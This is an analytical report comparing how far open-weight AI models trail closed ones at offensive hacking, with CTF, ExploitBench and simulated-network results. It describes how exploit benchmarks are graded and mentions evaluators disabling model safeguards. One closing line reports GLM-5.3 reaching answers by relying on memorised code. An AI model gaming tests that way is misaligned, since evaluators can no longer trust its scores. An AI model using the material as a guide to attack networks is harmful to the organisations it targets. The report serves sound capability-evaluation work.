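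For example, CTF-Archive consists of 285 difficult puzzles from a training platform built at Arizona State University. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of them, which gives it odds of 70.5/29.5, or 2.39. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, which gives it odds of 39.3/60.7, or 0.65. GPT-5.5's odds are about 3.7 times GLM-5.2's, and 400 × log₁₀(3.7) is roughly 227 points. The last column of the table lists the results of the same calculation for the other models.

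| Model | Access | CTF-Archive score (standard error) | Points above or below GLM-5.2 on this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 70.5% (2.7) | +227 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | 65.6% (2.8) | +188 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 48.4% (3.0) | +64 |
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | 39.3% (2.9) | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | open-weight | 32% (estimated from some of the puzzles) | −55 |

With 285 puzzles, chance alone makes the figure of 227 uncertain by about 60 points either way. A bigger problem is that the calculation treats all puzzles as equally hard, which makes the gap between two models look smaller than it is.

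Comparing average scores understates the gap between two models when tasks vary much in difficulty. Suppose one model is 400 points better than another, so its odds of solving each task are ten times as high, and half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The weaker model has odds of 10 on the easy tasks (91%) and 0.1 on the hard ones (9%), for an average of 50%. The stronger model has odds of 100 (99%) and 1 (50%), for an average of 74.5%. The averages alone give an odds ratio of 2.9, or 186 points, which is less than half the true gap because the stronger model has almost no room to do better on the easy tasks. CAISI avoids this by estimating each task's difficulty along with the models' capabilities. If the puzzles in CTF-Archive vary much in difficulty, GPT-5.5's real lead on them is more than 227 points.

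Estimating how difficult each task is also lets CAISI compare models that took different tests, as long as enough tasks overlap. CAISI used this method to estimate DeepSeek V4-Pro's score in the table, and to place older models on the chart partly from their results on the old benchmarks Cybench and CVE-Bench.

Results from a single test can be very misleading. In NIST's tests, GPT-5 led Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from November 2025, by 73.5% to 40.0% on Cybench and by 65.6% to 50.5% on CVE-Bench. By the rough method above, GPT-5's lead is about 250 points on Cybench and about 110 on CVE-Bench. Kimi K3's position on CAISI's scale has a much wider margin of error than the others because it is based on one benchmark of 41 exploit-building tasks.

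The method's main simplification is to describe all of a model's hacking skill with one number. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive but lost to it at building exploits. A single ranking can't show both results, and CAISI's estimate of a model depends partly on which skills its tests cover. CAISI says it chose to use one number because that predicts results well. The method is probably good enough to establish that GLM-5.2 is closer to Opus 4.6 than to GPT-5.5.

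### Epoch AI's longer figure

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI on 16 October 2026, estimates that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 had by then replaced GLM-5.2 as the best open-weight model on Epoch's scale, so the estimate might suggest that the lag had grown by two or three months since July.

Barry used the Cyber ECI, a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The general index is closely related to CAISI's method. Epoch estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and steepness (how sharply scores rise as models improve). It uses a model's overall score on each benchmark, whereas CAISI uses results on individual tasks. The two scales also have different units, so ten points on Epoch's index can't be compared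 with ten points on CAISI's.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the cyber scores:

| Model | Access | Release | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 5 March 2026 | 157 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | 7 April 2026 | 165 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 23 April 2026 | 162 |
| GLM-5.3 | open-weight | August 2026 | 160 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | closed | by October 2026 | 171 |

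Epoch seems to have counted its lag of six to seven months back from the day of its comparison in mid-October, since the frontier passed GLM-5.3's level in March or early April, when it rose from 157 to 165. AISI counts back from the release of the open model. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and the first closed model in the table to score at least 160 is Mythos Preview, from April. By AISI's method, the lag is therefore four to five months, similar to what AISI found for GLM-5.2.

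Both ways of counting are reasonable. AISI measures how long open developers take to catch up with a given closed model. Epoch measures how old the best freely available ability is on a given day, and that age grows every day until someone releases a better open model. Putting figures from both methods on one trend line would make the gap appear to widen even if it hadn't.

The scores are also somewhat uncertain because, as Mantell and Stewart warn, some come from only a few tests. GLM-5.3 sits two points below GPT-5.5 and three above GPT-5.4, so small errors could change which model it appears to match. Such errors are less likely to explain its 11-point gap from the October leaders.

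### Measuring difficulty in hours

Other researchers have measured hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. The method comes from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. Evaluators measure each task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. For each model, they fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate on the curve is 50%.

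*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes an early version from June 2025. Peters fitted such curves across five cybersecurity benchmarks, giving each model only one attempt per task. The best models then had a horizon of six minutes, and this horizon had been doubling about every five months.

The AI safety firm Lyptus Research published a larger study in 2026. Ten professional security experts took part, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. They helped set the human times for a new collection of 291 tasks, according to Jack Clark's summary of the study in 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*. The study also used seven existing benchmarks, including Cybench and CyberGym. With a budget of two million tokens, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of about 3.2 hours. The horizon of the best models had doubled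 every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019 overall.

GLM-5, the open-weight model that Z.ai released on 11 February 2026, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. That puts it level with the closed models of late August 2025, soon after GPT-5 came out. The doubling time is also 5.7 months, so if the researchers measured the lag along their trend line, GLM-5 could manage tasks of perhaps an hour and a half, about half as long as the closed frontier could.

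This is easier to picture than a difference of 227 points, but it depends on how long human experts take to do the tasks. Their times include reading, typing and false starts, and a model may easily do a long, routine task but be unable to do a short one that needs a single clever idea. This problem affects the estimated lag less than the horizons themselves, because the open and closed models faced the same tasks.

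### Hacking compared with general ability

If open models trailed by the same amount in everything, hacking would need no separate explanation. The evidence on this is mixed.

For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models* (October 2025) reported an average lag of three months and a score gap of about seven points. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the averages since January at four months and eight points. The gap in general ability thus stayed about the same or grew slightly over a period in which AISI saw the lag in hacking shrink. In September 2026, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind on one unusual skill, reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

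Epoch puts the lag of open-weight models at four months in general ability and six to seven in cybersecurity, which suggests that open developers find hacking harder to copy. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which it judged to be four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. It rated the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. One weak spot was CAISI's own private software-engineering test, on which GLM-5.2 did much worse than Opus 4.6.

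Part of the conflict disappears if the Epoch cyber figure is counted from GLM-5.3's release, because the lag is then four to five months, about the same as the general lag. The rest may be noise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's general index, between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so it was four to five months behind. But Epoch's margin of error runs from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5, from August 2025, is above the lower end, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, is below the upper end. Taken literally, the margin means Kimi K2.6 could be anywhere from more than eight months behind to level with the best. Some of that uncertainty probably affects all the models on the index alike, so comparisons between them should be more precise than this range suggests. Still, these measurements can't establish a difference of only one or two months between cybersecurity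 and everything else.

### Whether the lag is still shrinking

The table lists the estimates in order of the open models' release dates. Each lag is the time from the closed model's release to the open model's, except for GLM-5, which the researchers compared with a trend.

| Open-weight model | Release | Closed match | Lag | Source and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | January–September 2025 | various | 6–10 months | AISI, internal tests |
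| GLM-5 | February 2026 | trend, about August 2025 | 5.7 months | Lyptus Research, task times |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI, short tasks |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI, short tasks; CAISI, combined scale |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months | AISI, simulated networks |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Mythos Preview | 4–5 months | Mantell and Stewart's scores |
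| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026, weights November | Mythos 5 | 4–5 months | AISI, simulated networks |

The lag was clearly longer in 2025, but it has shown no visible trend since the spring of 2026. In December, AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while openly available models had become more capable. In July, AISI had left open whether open developers would follow the spring jump in closed models' ability. They did, since Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which AISI takes to represent the closed frontier of June 2026. This took them about as long as following smaller advances had.

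The December comparison used three new simulated networks, a type of test on which open models were weaker in July. The lag on simulated networks fell from nearly seven months in July to four or five in December, which would be further progress for open models. But the December networks were different from July's, so AISI's more cautious reading seems right.

It is also unclear how much the earlier narrowing meant, because what a lag in months means depends on how fast the closed frontier moves. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of task frontier models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that length doubles every *D* months, frontier models can complete tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as a model *L* months behind can. At AISI's estimated pace, closed models could handle tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long with a lag of six to ten months,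 and 1.8 to 2.8 times as long with a lag of four to seven months, so open models did get closer.

In November 2025, however, AISI had estimated a doubling time about twice as long. If that estimate was right for the frontier in 2025, the old lag of six to ten months meant that closed models could complete tasks only about 1.6 to 2.1 times as long as open models could. Open models would then have been no closer in ability in mid-2026 than a year earlier, and the lag in months would have shrunk only because closed models were improving faster. AISI's later estimate covers the whole period since late 2024 and uses more data, which favours the first reading, but a drop of two or three months in the lag is weak evidence by itself that open models are catching up in ability.

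Meanwhile, closed models have kept improving. According to Martin, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already broken through a simulated network that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on computer security, expects open-weight models to match the best closed models of December 2026 sometime in 2027. If the lag stays at four to seven months, that should happen in the spring or summer.

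## Finding flaws and building exploits

Most of the lag estimates average over many kinds of task. Breaking into real-world software takes two skills, finding a flaw and turning it into a working exploit, and open-weight models got good at finding flaws first. GLM-5.2, the leading open model of June 2026, found 7 bugs in a small test where GPT-5.5 found 11, but it completed no exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine. Its successor GLM-5.3, released two months later, completed 7 of them.

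### Finding flaws

Most published vulnerabilities are not a fair test of whether a model can find flaws, because their write-ups and patches end up in training data. In April 2026 the security researcher Noah Lebovic avoided this problem with a private test of ten scenarios built on real, unpublished vulnerabilities. GLM-5.1, the model Z.ai released before GLM-5.2, came first.

DeepSeek V4 appeared the same month, and *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, a follow-up to Lebovic's test, covers both versions. The smaller one, V4 Flash, did not reach a full exploit in any scenario. V4 Pro alone did not beat the best earlier open-weight result, but together with GLM-5.1 it did. People can use several models on the same target, whether they download open ones or subscribe to closed ones, so scores for single models somewhat understate what is available. The follow-up also argues that most real use is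 limited by cost, not by a fixed number of tokens. Comparing models at equal cost favours the open ones, which are usually cheaper per token.

With only ten scenarios, a model that solves seven could have a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. GLM-5.1's first place is therefore good evidence that it was among the leading models in April, but weak evidence that it was ahead of the others. The test is private to keep its answers out of training data, so outsiders can't check it.

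Vincenzo Iozzo, another security researcher, compared open-weight models with Claude Opus and found that a better harness closed most of the gap. Judging the models themselves from this result requires knowing how much a better harness helps the closed models.

In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini ran eight models, one at a time, in the harness that their company, Hacktron, uses for its security reviews. They also ran two of the models in the model makers' own harnesses. Hacktron sells those reviews and works with OpenAI, so it gains if readers conclude that the harness matters a lot. The target was Fider, a small open-source web application for collecting users' feedback. Two other companies' AI tools had reported bugs in Fider, and its maintainers had fixed fifteen of them after the models' stated training cutoffs. The models could read the code and write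 test scripts, but had no internet access.

| Model | Access | Harness | Bugs found (of 15) | Critical or high severity (of 7) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | closed | Hacktron | 11 | 7 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | Hacktron | 11 | 6 | 77% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | closed | Hacktron | 9 | 6 | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 | open-weight | Hacktron | 8 | 6 | 69% |
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | Hacktron | 7 | 5 | 60% |
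| GPT-5.5 | closed | Codex | 7 | 4 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | Hacktron | 6 | 4 | 46% |
| Kimi K2.7 | open-weight | Hacktron | 6 | 4 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | Claude Code | 5 | 4 | 43% |
| MiniMax M3 | open-weight | Hacktron | 3 | 2 | 20% |

The weighted scores are consistent with five points for a critical bug, three for a high-severity bug and one for a medium-severity bug. That is how GPT-5.5 scores 89% despite missing four of the fifteen bugs.

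DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 in Hacktron's harness beat GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own product. But GPT-5.5 improved far more than Opus 4.8 when moved to Hacktron's harness, and then led the best open model by 20 points. So an open model in a good harness can catch up with a closed model in an ordinary one, but can fall behind again when both use the good harness. The comparison with Codex matters more for misuse. A criminal with GLM-5.2 and a well-built harness would have found as many of these bugs as a Codex customer with GPT-5.5, and more of the serious ones.

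These results come from a single small application, and one looks odd. Opus 4.8 did worse than Sonnet 4.6, an older and cheaper model from the same company. Pedhapati and his co-authors guess that safeguards interfered, or that extra reasoning led Opus to drop real findings. If safeguards were the cause, the test measured what Opus was permitted to do, and its score is weak evidence of its skill. The scores also leave out false alarms, which somebody has to check by hand. One of the three critical bugs was missed by every open model and found only by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The team estimates that open models are three to six months behind, which agrees with the government estimates, but fifteen bugs are too few to support a figure that exact.

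Axios reported in June that two more security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, had rated GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at finding and investigating flaws. These companies sell security products too. Lebovic's test is the best designed of the group but has the fewest scenarios. Still, the results agree well enough to show that by mid-2026 open-weight models were about as good as many closed models at finding bugs in ordinary software.

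### How ExploitBench grades an exploit

Building exploits is easier to measure, thanks to one benchmark that several governments have used. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) criticize earlier tests for counting a crash as success. Their benchmark uses 41 flaws, all from 2024 or later, in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly (a compact format for fast programs on web pages) in Chrome, Edge and many other products. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable build, its source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it.

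The model therefore doesn't have to discover the flaw, like an attacker during the patch gap. The task is still hard enough that Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws against the version of V8 then in use.

Lee and Brumley divide the way from flaw to full control into 16 steps, which they call flags and group into five tiers:

| Tier | What the submitted code has to do | Flags |
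|---|---|---|
| 5 | run the faulty part of the program | 2 |
| 4 | trigger the flaw, for example by crashing only the unpatched build | 3 |
| 3 | control memory inside V8's sandbox, an area meant to contain such flaws | 4 |
| 2 | control memory outside the sandbox | 5 |
| 1 | take over which instructions the program runs, up to arbitrary code execution | 2 |

Arbitrary code execution means the attacker can make the program run any code they choose. A model that achieves it gets all 16 flags for that flaw.

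A program awards the flags by running the submitted code, so a model gets nothing for claiming success. To test whether the code can read an area of memory, for instance, the program puts a random number there and checks whether the code returns it. The number changes every time, which prevents guessing and copying. Each model has 300 turns per flaw, and a turn is one round of reasoning plus one command. Lee and Brumley chose this limit over a spending limit because a dollar buys very different amounts of work from different developers' models.

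In the first results, published in May 2026, the eight publicly available models tested could routinely reach the faulty code and cause crashes, but almost none got close to full control. GPT-5.5 took over the program's instructions on one flaw, and achieved arbitrary code execution on the same flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own harness. No other public model achieved arbitrary code execution on any flaw. The restricted Mythos Preview did so on 18 of the 41 flaws.

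### Open models in July

CAISI ran ExploitBench for its July assessment of GLM-5.2, with the outer filters on the closed models switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the flags. Opus 4.8 captured 38.1%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%, each with a standard error of about one point. GLM-5.2 averaged between three and four flags per flaw, and a model needs five to complete the two lowest tiers. It mostly got no further than triggering a flaw, and often failed to do that.

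Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment in which Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's own figure for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark was slightly lower, so differences of two or three points between reports mean little.

Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models did so on 20 on average. Its overall score of 32% was a solid improvement on GLM-5.2's, but a model that triggered all 41 flaws and got no further would score 5/16, or 31%. The gap in code execution was the strongest evidence for the Commerce Department's view that talk of parity was mistaken, and in July the department was right about exploit building.

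### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and reported that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Developers choose which of their results to publish, so the independent tests that followed are stronger evidence.

In its 17 September assessment, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks. The model scored about 9.8 out of 16 flags per flaw on ExploitBench, or 61%. This is higher than Z.ai's own figure because CAISI gave the model three tries at each flaw and kept the best.

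The most detailed account comes from Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government agency for information technology. On 2 October, the institute reported that the ability to build advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based this finding on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had already replaced, and published a new evaluation on 30 October. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes how the new evaluation nearly went wrong.

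In the institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 flags out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. According to the logs, GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing to the grader on 32 of the 41 flaws. The evaluators changed three settings that govern how the harness handles a model's reasoning and ran both models again. This time GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37. With only the first run, the institute could have wrongly reported that GLM-5.3 was much worse than GLM-5.2 at building exploits. It could not tell which of the three changes had made the difference.

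With one try per flaw, GLM-5.3 reached the top tier on eight flaws and achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of those. Opus 4.8 reached the top tier on one flaw and GLM-5.2 on none. GLM-5.3 reached at least tier 3 on 31 flaws, compared with 19 for Opus 4.8 and 5 for GLM-5.2. The comparison with Opus is a little unfair because the institute did not rerun Opus with the new settings. But CAISI's higher score for Opus 4.8 comes to only about 6.1 flags, so GLM-5.3 would still be ahead.

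The whole run took about 74 hours and cost an estimated $679, or less than $100 for each of the seven finished exploits, including the cost of failed attempts. Epoch AI's Firefox exploits cost roughly ten times as much each.

The Japanese institute lists several reasons to interpret its result cautiously. The exploits attacked only V8, in a test environment. A complete browser has further protections around the engine, which an attacker would also have to get through before controlling the computer. The flaws were also public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included analyses of them, or even exploits. And the grader checks that the code did what it was supposed to do, but not that it used the intended flaw. The institute also warns that a failure under one set of conditions does not prove that the ability is missing, because people who run an open-weight model can freely change its tools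 and instructions.

### Flags and finished exploits

The table lists the independent ExploitBench results. The counts in the last column come from Lee and Brumley for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, from the joint assessment for Kimi K3 and the American average, and from the Japanese institute for the rest.

| Model | Access | Flags, CAISI | Flags, UK AISI and CAISI | Flags, Japanese institute | Flaws with arbitrary code execution (of 41) |
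|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | 21.4% | 24% | 21.0% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | – | 32% | – | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | open-weight | about 61% (best of three tries) | – | 52.1% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 38.1% | – | 32.6% | at most 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 40.7% | – | – | 0 (1 in OpenAI's own harness) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | 57.2% | – | – | 18 |
| Leading US models in July, average | closed | – | – | – | 20 |

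GLM-5.3 collects about as many flags as Mythos Preview but finishes far fewer exploits. The same share of flags can reflect very different performances. A model that triggers all 41 flaws but never gets further collects 205 of the 656 available flags, while a model that fully exploits 13 flaws and gets nowhere with the other 28 collects 208. Both score about 31%, but only the second model's results would be useful to an attacker.

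The same arithmetic gives rough figures for the two real models. GLM-5.3's 8.34 flags per flaw make 342 in total, of which 112 come from its seven finished exploits. The other 230 are spread over 34 flaws, nearly seven each, so on a typical flaw it got some control of memory and then stalled. Mythos Preview's 57.2% is about 375 flags, of which 288 come from its 18 finished exploits, leaving fewer than four for each remaining flaw. It seems to have either finished an exploit or stalled early. These figures come from different evaluators, who may not have allowed the same number of tries, so the true difference in finished exploits could well be smaller than 7 against 18.

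The two models are much closer in Anthropic's own comparison. Fasano and colleagues counted working exploits in 50 of GLM-5.3's 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. With counts of this size, chance would often produce a difference of about ten, so the test does not show that either model is better. Anthropic has a motive to find GLM-5.3 impressive, but its finding agrees with the flag scores from two governments.

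The 50 successes can't be compared with the 7 flaws either, because they are counts of different things, attempts and flaws. If a model gets ten tries at each flaw and succeeds every time on one easy flaw, it has ten successful attempts but only one exploited flaw. Mythos Preview has captured 57% of the flags, exploited 44% of the flaws and succeeded in 14% of its attempts, depending on who measured it and what they counted. Comparing one model's flag score with another's success rate could therefore misstate the gap between them.

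Z.ai's reported figures show the same effect. GLM-5.3's share of flags on ExploitBench was 70% of Mythos 5's. On ExploitGym, a larger benchmark that gives no credit for partial progress, GLM-5.3 had 130 successes to Mythos 5's 247, or 53% as many.

Finished exploits are the better guide to what an unskilled criminal could do with a model today, while flags are more useful for anticipating what later models could do. From GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3, the number of finished exploits stayed at zero while the share of flags rose by eight points in the joint assessment. The next leading open model finished seven exploits. A half-built exploit may also be very useful to an expert who can finish it.

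### What Z.ai changed

GLM-5.3 is no larger than GLM-5.2. According to Z.ai's model card, both have the same base model (the network after its initial, very long training on text), and every gain came from post-training. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also describes added training data and environments that rewarded finding flaws. Z.ai claims the model scores 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws.

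In the model card, however, Z.ai lists the result under "Emergent Cyber Capability" and writes that the skill "developed faster than we expected". The gains were largest in the later stages of exploitation, where GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's scores. Both accounts could be true if Z.ai trained the model to find flaws and it became better at exploiting them than planned. But calling the skill emergent is also convenient for a company that has just published a capable hacking tool, and outsiders can't check what Z.ai expected. The doubling is real, since the Japanese institute measured a rise from 3.37 flags to 8.34.

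If Z.ai's account is accurate, a developer who trains a model to find bugs for defenders should expect it to get better at attacking too. The jump would also have taken about two months, without a new base model. Another group with enough computing power and suitable practice tasks could presumably have started from GLM-5.2's published weights and made some of the same gains.

Open models can do more than a standard run of ExploitBench shows, even without more training. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with up to 2,000 turns per flaw. Under the benchmark's original stopping rule, more than nine in ten runs ended early because the model declared that it was finished or stuck. When the researchers had the models continue, the average rose from 3.07 flags to 4.90 for DeepSeek and from 3.02 to 5.39 for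 MiMo.

Most of the extra progress came early. DeepSeek gained 1.57 flags on average between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. It gained about half as much on the flaws Mythos Preview had failed on as on the other 21. MiMo's score on those 21 rose from 32.4% under the original rule to 67.0% in the best longer set-up, with flags pooled from three runs in both cases. GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% on the same flaws, but with only 300 turns, and nobody has published a result for it with 2,000.

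## Attacking simulated networks

A working exploit usually gives an intruder control of one program or one machine. The files worth stealing tend to be elsewhere, behind other accounts. To reach them, the intruder has to explore the network, find a password or a badly configured service, use it to get into a second machine, and repeat the process from there. A password may open a server that the intruder discovers only hours later.

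Short tasks hardly test whether a model can recover from its mistakes. If it takes a wrong turn in a capture-the-flag puzzle, the evaluators can start another attempt with an empty memory. In a long attack, the model has to notice by itself that an approach has failed, then go back and try another without forgetting what it has learned.

Small differences in reliability on single steps can also become large differences over a whole attack. If an attack has 32 steps and a model has a 95% chance of getting through each one, it completes the whole attack 19% of the time (0.95³²). With a 98% chance per step, it does so 52% of the time. Cyber ranges are less regular than this, because some steps are harder than others and a model can retry a step that failed.

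### The Last Ones

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network with about 20 machines across four subnets (separate sections of the network). The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 followed with 2 of 10 (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 runs. It was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 runs (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026).

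The open-weight models AISI tested in July were far below this level. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability. Results on AISI's other ranges were broadly similar.

Kimi K3 did better a few weeks later, reaching step 17 on average in the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, so the other nine must have averaged about 15 steps, less than half the attack. The two organizations concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

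By then, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, with the best two completing it in 6 and 7 of 10 runs. The range was becoming too easy to show differences between the leading models, and AISI had started building harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre.

### Three harder networks

In December, AISI published a comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 on three of these new ranges. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the set-up. Both models used the same harness, with the hacking tools included in the Kali Linux operating system, and neither had internet access. Each attempt had a budget of 200 million tokens. AISI disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5 and ran Kimi K3.1 Pro unmodified through an online service.

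The first range, Doing Life, is a small corporate network that follows baseline security guidance. Every machine runs antivirus software, weaker login methods are turned off, and machines sign their network traffic cryptographically, which makes it harder to tamper with. The model starts inside the network and must complete a 23-step attack.

In the advanced version, the model starts outside the network with no passwords. At first, it can attack only a vulnerable website that AISI deliberately left exposed. The machines behind the website have current patches, and ordinary accounts have fewer privileges.

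The third range, Zero Energy, is the hardest. AISI planted a route for the attacker to find in the other two ranges but not in this one, and a security review of Zero Energy found no known way in.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | completed 3 of 10, average step 20 of 23 | completed 2 of 10, average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | completed 1 of 10 | completed 0 of 10, best run reached step 21 of 23 |
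| Zero Energy | completed 0 of 12 | completed 0 of 12 |

AISI called the two models comparable, which puts the lag at about four and a half months. It concluded that both can autonomously attack networks like Doing Life and work around the antivirus software, at about $42 per successful run for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot said in October it had cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. The model Moonshot offered still matched Mythos 5 on these networks.

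### Three successes against two

Kimi K3.1 Pro's 3–2 win on Doing Life is no evidence that it is the better hacker. The two models had five successes between them, so 3–2 was the closest possible result.

Ten runs per model could also fail to reveal a large difference in the other direction. Suppose Mythos 5 had a 40% chance of completing Doing Life on each run and Kimi K3.1 Pro had a 20% chance. Kimi K3.1 Pro would still complete more of its ten runs than Mythos 5 about 11% of the time, and the two would tie about 12% of the time. If both models had a 25% chance, one would complete more runs than the other in roughly four out of five comparisons, just by luck.

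To distinguish a true success rate of 30% from one of 20%, AISI would need about 290 runs of each model. (This assumes the usual statistical standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.)

The same goes for the advanced version. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, so Mythos 5 may be just as capable of completing it as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The average number of steps is somewhat better evidence because it also includes failed runs, and the averages were close on both versions of Doing Life. "Comparable" is a fair description of these results, but AISI acknowledges that it can't rule out modest differences.

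A few runs are enough to show that one model is better than another when the difference is large. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and Kimi K3.1 Pro in none of its 12. If the two models were equally good, the odds against all 12 successes in those 24 runs being GPT-6.2 Astra's would be about 2.7 million to one.

### A network with no planted route

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a test of whether a model can find and exploit a way in even though the designers worked through the likely threats and had the security design reviewed. To get through it, a model has to find something the designers missed, whereas every step of The Last Ones and Doing Life has a solution that the builders know about.

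Three OpenAI models attempted the simulated network attack, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that an error in the test's set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The models also ran without their cyber safeguards, so AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as they are in public use.

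Still, this is a much clearer difference between open and closed models than any on Doing Life. The Commerce Department could cite it as evidence of a large American lead at the end of 2026, but it is less reassuring for a company whose network looks more like Doing Life. AISI concluded that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 can compromise a well-secured network with no known weaknesses.

### Tests by two private firms

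The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 in October 2026 on 13 attack scenarios that drew on real incidents. The model had to choose between attack paths, coordinate steps that depended on each other and recover when an approach failed. It completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Unlike AISI's December test, this one used the published weights, as Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, notes. (The title refers to separate tests, in which GLM-5.3 relied on memorised code.)

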